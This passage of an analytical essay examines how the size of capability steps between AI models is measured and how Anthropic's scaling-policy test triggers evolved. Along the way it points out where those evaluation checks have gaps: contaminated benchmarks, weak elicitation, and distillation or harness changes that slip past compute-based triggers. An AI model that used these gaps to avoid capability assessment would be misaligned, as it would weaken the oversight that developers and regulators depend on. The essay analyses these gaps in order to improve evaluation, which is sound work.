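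Contamination can have the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on the software's release notes. These 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem.

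OpenAI audited a benchmark on which its own models compete, but Epoch AI also rates the benchmark as flawed in *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI says it significantly upgraded its harness for this benchmark in February 2026, so part of any step between scores from before and after that date may come from the harness.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), while experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). Many of the faults make correct fixes fail, but some tests check too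 little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers put 9.4 percent of the benchmark in this second category, and the agents put 4.1 percent.

The best model scored 80.3 percent, which means it passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, at most 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have passed them because the tests check too little, or by guessing unstated requirements or remembering the original fix, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

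Even an honest developer can report a step that is too small or too large if the test is faulty or contaminated. Faulty tests often make the step look smaller. Suppose 30 percent of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and a new model solves 80 percent of the sound ones where the old model solved 50 percent. The measured score rises from 35 to 56 percent, a step of 21 points instead of 30. Tests that accept almost any answer have a similar effect, because weak and strong models get the same credit. Contamination makes the step look larger if more of the test was in the new model's training data than in the old one's.

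### The same protocol or the best one

A fixed protocol leaves developers less room to choose favorable conditions. ARC Prize tests models itself because companies can differ in how they select tasks and prompt models for the scores they report. Its testing policy requires a single run of openly available code and a label for the harness. A single run prevents anyone from picking the best of several but leaves all the random error in the score. The rules have also been hard to follow as models change. ARC Prize caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every published run of Astra on the hidden games cost more than $17,000.

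Private tests make contamination less likely. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a policy of reporting top scores only on private tasks. To test leading commercial models, ARC Prize has to send these tasks to the companies' systems, so it requires the companies to agree not to retain the data. It also tracks the gap between scores on public and private tasks, since a narrowing gap may mean that the private tasks have leaked. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, which limits the damage from leaks but makes it harder to compare models over time. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find, because outside engineers can't inspect the tasks as they could with SWE-bench.

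Outside testers have less reason to favor a particular result, but they depend on developers for access. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and to what METR calls a "railfree" version of the model. In return, METR's report needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

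These remedies don't settle whether to use the same protocol for both models or the best one for each. The same protocol makes scores comparable, while the best protocol gives a better estimate of the most a model can do. When both use the Standard harness, Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2 percent and GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7 percent, a gap of 32.5 points. But Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, has a harness whose makers claim 99.95 percent for Opus 5, and TNW reports that the model also cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. That leaves almost no gap with Astra's 99.9 percent. Even if the Strands figure is correct, it doesn't show that the models are equally capable, because both have reached the top of the scale.

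Using the same protocol for both models can favor one of them. For example, a harness that discards private reasoning puts a model trained to rely on that reasoning at a disadvantage. With best-effort elicitation, nobody can prove they found the best method, and testers rarely put equal effort into both models. They may have had months to learn how to use the old model and only days with the new one. The new model's score is then more likely to be too low, which makes the step look smaller than it is.

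A developer can test both models with a fixed protocol and again with the best methods it knows, instead of choosing one approach. In the example at the start, it would report a step of 10 points with the plain prompt and 25 points with tools and long reasoning. A limit on step size should use the larger figure, because users can also give the models tools. Using both approaches doubles the testing and requires keeping the old model available. The developer would also have to repeat the tests when someone finds a better method, since the measured step between two finished models can grow after both are in use.

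## Rules that require tests after a step of a given size

Measuring a step improves safety only if someone acts on the result. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy that required tests after a step of a given size. It has since revised the policy several times, and the revisions show what happened when it tried to apply these measures to its own models.

### The 2023 rule as an argument

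Anthropic (2023) combined a testing interval with a safety buffer, both in units of effective compute. The reasoning behind the rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The tests give a warning when a model has a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.
2. Anthropic tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run.
3. Every model at or above the warning level sets off the warning.
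4. A model that passes one round of tests will therefore still be below the dangerous level at the next round.

Suppose the dangerous level is 600 units of effective compute and the warning level is 100. A model at 99 units passes. By the next tests it has reached 396 units and sets off the warning, but its effective compute could still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it became dangerous. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue during testing.

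That margin leaves little time. If the method and the number of chips stay the same, compute grows in proportion to time, so a run that reaches 396 units on day 30 reaches 600 on about day 45. Anthropic's later policy gives about a month as the ideal time for testing a model and deciding what to do. With tests that long, this run would pass the dangerous level about two weeks before the results arrived, unless Anthropic paused it.

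If the rule failed and a model passed the dangerous level during training, Anthropic planned to immediately lock down access to the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. The company also suggested that more dangerous levels might require tests at every twofold increase, or a larger buffer.

The first premise requires Anthropic to convert a dangerous ability into an amount of compute. It has to know that a model that barely triggers the warning would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, because its techniques couldn't confidently predict one. Instead, it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly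 smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

A dangerous ability can jump while general abilities improve smoothly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. If this index rises by about 14 points a year, as the general one does, seven months is about 8 points. A sixfold increase in compute should add only about 7 points to the general index at the mean slope, so a jump like this could use up the whole buffer.

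The third premise, that the tests catch every model at the warning level, depends on how well testers elicit a model's abilities. If better prompts and tools would multiply a model's effective compute by another 1.5, a model that testers place at 396 is really at about 600. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they reviewed increased effective compute by more than a factor of 5. Testers who missed one of those techniques could place a model at 99 and pass it when it was really at 495, and it would become dangerous after growing by another fifth. Anthropic found in a review that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though the company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

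Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar frameworks, but they chose different intervals. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of 2023 called for tests after a twofold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 aimed for tests after a sixfold increase, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Whether an interval is short enough depends on the buffer. A sixfold interval would use up all of Anthropic's buffer and leave no time for testing, while a twofold one would leave a factor of 3.

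### Why Anthropic added a calendar

The 2023 rule also required tests every three months, because there was no agreed unit for measuring improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Time is a workable substitute if post-training improves at a steady pace, but it gives a month in which a company discovers how to train reasoning models the same weight as any other month.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) informally estimates that post-training improvements are equivalent to a threefold increase in effective compute each year. At that rate, three months of improvements are worth a factor of about 1.3, and six months about 1.7. If a model gains almost fourfold from pretraining and almost three months' worth of post-training improvements before its next tests, the total increase is about 5.3-fold, which is within the sixfold buffer. Six months of post-training improvements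 would bring the total to about 6.9-fold and exceed the buffer.

Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six in October 2024. It had found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. It had also finished its latest round three days late and thought the extra time had improved the results.

The same revision dropped the fixed sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained that new research can make such specific methods outdated, and that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict exactly how large a buffer it needed. These are good reasons not to rely on the number 6. But Anthropic had justified the fourfold interval on the grounds that it was smaller than the buffer, and it kept the interval without giving a new reason for its size.

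Anthropic replaced the buffer with a judgment. After a fourfold step or six months of post-training progress, it had to make the case that the model was still far enough below each dangerous level and informally forecast how much the test results would improve before the next full round of testing. If a model was only just below a dangerous level, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.

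A clear strength of the revised rule is that it compares each model with the last one fully assessed, so untested steps accumulate. Two consecutive 3.9-fold steps make a 15-fold step, so the second triggers a full assessment. A rule that compared each model only with its immediate predecessor would miss both steps, and the EU's one-third rule might too.

### From a multiple to "significantly more capable"

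Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because of its experience with biological risks. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

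Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect in July 2026, doesn't tie assessments to any multiple of effective compute. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an analysis whenever it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

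These triggers can cover steps that a compute interval misses, such as a gain from reinforcement learning. They also cover models that never reach customers. However, the policy gives no number for "significantly". According to R&D World, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 154.1 on Anthropic's internal capability index, Opus 4.8 scores 155.5 and Mythos Preview scores 158.3. An outsider can't tell from the policy whether the 2.8 points between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are significant. R&D World describes the gap in general capability as modest and the gap in hacking ability as vast, so whether the step is significant may depend on which ability Anthropic considers.

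The rewrite also changed the consequences of a measurement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes how Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Part of the justification was that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Milder consequences make it easier to report a result honestly, but they also mean that less happens when a model turns out to be dangerous. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite and became more positive on closer study, but they still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review only under narrow conditions.

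### From a thousandfold to doubled progress

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the pace of progress instead of the ability of a single model. It is meant to identify when AI systems dramatically speed up AI research. Its unit has changed from an input measure to an output measure.

In version 2.2, the threshold was a year in which the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average year by multiplying three factors:

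4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35

Two such years give 35 × 35, or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000. The result depends heavily on the informal estimate of 3 for post-training. A true factor of 2 would lower the threshold to about 550, and a factor of 4 would raise it to about 2,200.

Version 3.0 replaced the calculation with a phrase, which Williams and Freund quote as the ability to compress "two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. The two differ because researchers who get twice as much done may run short of chips and make much less than twice the progress.

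Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses the first meaning. Its threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" compared with the rate it would expect if AI had made no significant contribution to AI research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

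A footnote expresses the doubling in the old unit, effective compute. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows 9-fold, and doubled progress means growth of something like 81-fold. This agrees with the main text only if capabilities rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. The threshold also depends heavily on the baseline. Against the older estimate of 35-fold a year, 81-fold growth is only about 1.2 times the normal pace on a logarithmic scale.

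Version 3.4 added a second baseline, which requires progress to also be twice as fast as the fastest extended pace that Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions, over at least three generations of models. Anthropic decided not to count a case in which AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but other factors kept the overall pace constant or reduced it, because that trend might continue. The second baseline makes the threshold easier to observe, since the actual past pace is easier to measure than what the pace would have been without AI tools. However, a chip shortage could mask a large contribution from AI, which would then appear suddenly when the shortage ended.

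The acceleration that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 shows how much the second baseline matters. The later pace of 16 index points a year almost meets the first half of the threshold when measured against the earlier pace of about 8. If the later pace became the baseline, the threshold would be about 32.

### One model, and a ratio on both sides of two

Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress with its own version of the ECI, which its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview distinguishes from Epoch AI's public index. An unofficial summary of the card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes the method. Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link these to Epoch AI's public data, so values on the two indices aren't directly comparable. Like Ho and colleagues, Anthropic compares the slopes of two lines, but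 it splits its trend at a particular earlier model. If the later slope is twice the earlier one, the rate of progress has doubled.

*Overview*, from the same unofficial summary, reports that the ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. The threshold falls within that range.

The ratio of the new rate of progress to the old depends heavily on where the data are split, as a simplified calculation shows. Anthropic's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 follow a line that rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. Suppose the later line starts on the old one and ends at Mythos Preview. If it starts six months earlier, it rises by 6.8 points of normal progress plus the extra 5.8, or about 25 points a year, which is 1.9 times the old rate. If it starts two months earlier, the same extra 5.8 points raise the rate to about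 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old rate. A single strong model can therefore produce almost any ratio if the later line is short enough. Version 3.4's requirement of three generations makes the historical baseline steadier, but it doesn't specify how long the faster pace has to last.

Observers also disagree about whose progress the test should measure. *Over eight months of progress in two* treats the jump as a possible start of a faster trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz reports a calculation by Ramez Naam that suggests otherwise. By Naam's figures, Mythos Preview broke the trend of Anthropic's models but not the trend across all companies, because Claude models had gone from well below OpenAI's to slightly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that this analysis is meaningful. Version 2.2 referred to the world's most capable model, which would favor Naam's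 comparison across companies. But a company has a reason to look at its own models if it wants to know whether they are speeding up its research.

A high ratio would meet only half of the threshold, since automation must also plausibly explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by human researchers. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says its most direct evidence is also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details of the advance are sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information. Anthropic did not use the index to separate out AI's share; it examined where the gains came from. Tracing the gains this way can show who had an idea, but it is harder to tell how much longer the work would have taken without AI to write the code and run the experiments.

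The test also detects acceleration late. As Mowshowitz points out, it can't show the effect of researchers using Mythos Preview, which would appear only in models finished months later. In July, Anthropic concluded that its later model Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and didn't cross the threshold for acceleration caused by AI. Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests of autonomous work are fully saturated, which leaves the decision to impressions.

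### Four releases under each rule

Four imaginary releases show which steps would trigger tests under each kind of rule. The old model has 70 billion parameters and took 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train.

- Larger run: the developer uses the same method and four times the compute.
- Longer reinforcement learning: the developer keeps the same pretrained model and adds reinforcement learning worth 30 percent of the original compute.
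- Distilled model: the developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on text from a much larger internal one, using 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
- New harness: the weights stay the same, but the developer adds better tools and memory.

The gain for the larger run is forecast using the mean slope. The other gains are assumed: the reinforcement learning gain is assumed to equal the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and the harness gain to equal the gain from a fivefold increase in compute.

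| Release | Training compute | Effective compute, from pretraining | Index units | Horizon doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger run | 4× | 4× | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| Longer reinforcement learning | 1.3× | 1× | 0.56 | 3.0 |
| Distilled model | 0.35× | 2.4× | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| New harness | 1× | 1× | 0 or 0.27 | 0 or 1.4 |

A rule that requires tests after a fourfold increase in training compute or effective compute would apply only to the larger run. It would not apply to the reinforcement learning release, which is the largest step in the table. Under version 2.2, that release would need a full assessment only if six months' worth of post-training had accumulated or the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for one. A rule that requires tests after a gain of 0.23 units on the index would apply to both releases, but only after the developer had trained the models.

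The distilled model falls below every trigger, which matters mainly if nobody has tested the larger model. If the larger model took 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as in the earlier distillation example, it was a sevenfold step in compute from the old model. A rule that applies to every training run would have required tests then, but a rule that applies only to releases would not have, because the developer never released the larger model.

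If testers keep using the old harness, they find no step, and if they switch to the new one, they find a slightly larger step than the one from quadrupling compute. No input measure changes in either case. A calendar rule would eventually lead to a retest, but perhaps months after users got the new tools. A developer could avoid the delay by testing after any major change of harness, but it can't do this for harnesses that outsiders build.

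### Limiting inputs and checking results

A combined rule would limit the inputs before training and check the results afterwards. The developer would first use small models to compare the new method's efficiency with the old one's. If it limits each step to a fourfold increase in effective compute and the new method is 2.5 times as efficient, it can increase training compute by a factor of 4/2.5, or 1.6. The compute count would have to include reinforcement learning and any larger model used for distillation.

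After training, the developer would compare the measured gain with the forecast. If the two were close, it would run the usual safety tests. If the forecast was 0.23 units and the result is 0.56, the developer has taken a much larger step than it planned and should complete a full assessment before wider use or further training. The result would also be evidence that its small-scale experiments underestimate the new method's gains, so it should tighten the next limit.

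The limit makes a very large step less likely before anyone has built the model, and the check can reveal a gain that the forecast missed. Across the four releases, the combined rule covers the larger run and the distilled model's internal parent in advance, and the reinforcement learning and the new harness afterwards. The rule can still miss a jump in one dangerous ability that barely changes the index, so the check has to include separate tests for each danger.

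The faster AI progresses, the more of a developer's time these tests take up. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, a developer at the frontier takes a fourfold step about every 4.7 months, which leaves room for a full assessment lasting a month. At a thousandfold a year, fourfold steps come every 2.4 months and twofold steps every 1.2 months, so a developer that tested at every doubling would finish one assessment only days before the next was due. It would then have to slow down, automate the tests or allow larger steps between them, and allowing larger steps is a bad idea while AI research is accelerating.

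Output checks also cause false alarms. Suppose the rule requires a full assessment when the measured time horizon has doubled 1.2 times, about the effect of a fourfold step, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.4 doublings. A true step of 0.6 doublings would trigger an assessment about 7 percent of the time, and a true step of 2 doublings would fail to trigger one about 2 percent of the time. With a threshold of 0.8 doublings, the rule would almost never miss a step of 2 doublings, but about 31 percent of the 0.6-doubling steps would cause a false alarm.

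Adding triggers increases false alarms. If a rule has four triggers with independent errors, and each has a 7 percent chance of a false alarm, about a quarter of harmless steps will set off at least one. Version 2.2 limited the extra testing by using a quick preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive one. A combined rule could do the same, with low triggers for the quick tests and higher ones for the full assessment. The quick tests would still need good elicitation, or they would screen out the models that most needed the full assessment.

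The limit on inputs can hold back a model that would have turned out to be harmless. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. Williams and Freund accept that this is a real problem, but see it as a reason for Anthropic to push harder for regulation. A regulator could apply the same combined rule to every company without relying entirely on what the companies report. Cloud providers can check part of the compute count, and outside testers can measure the results if developers give them access to both the old and new models.
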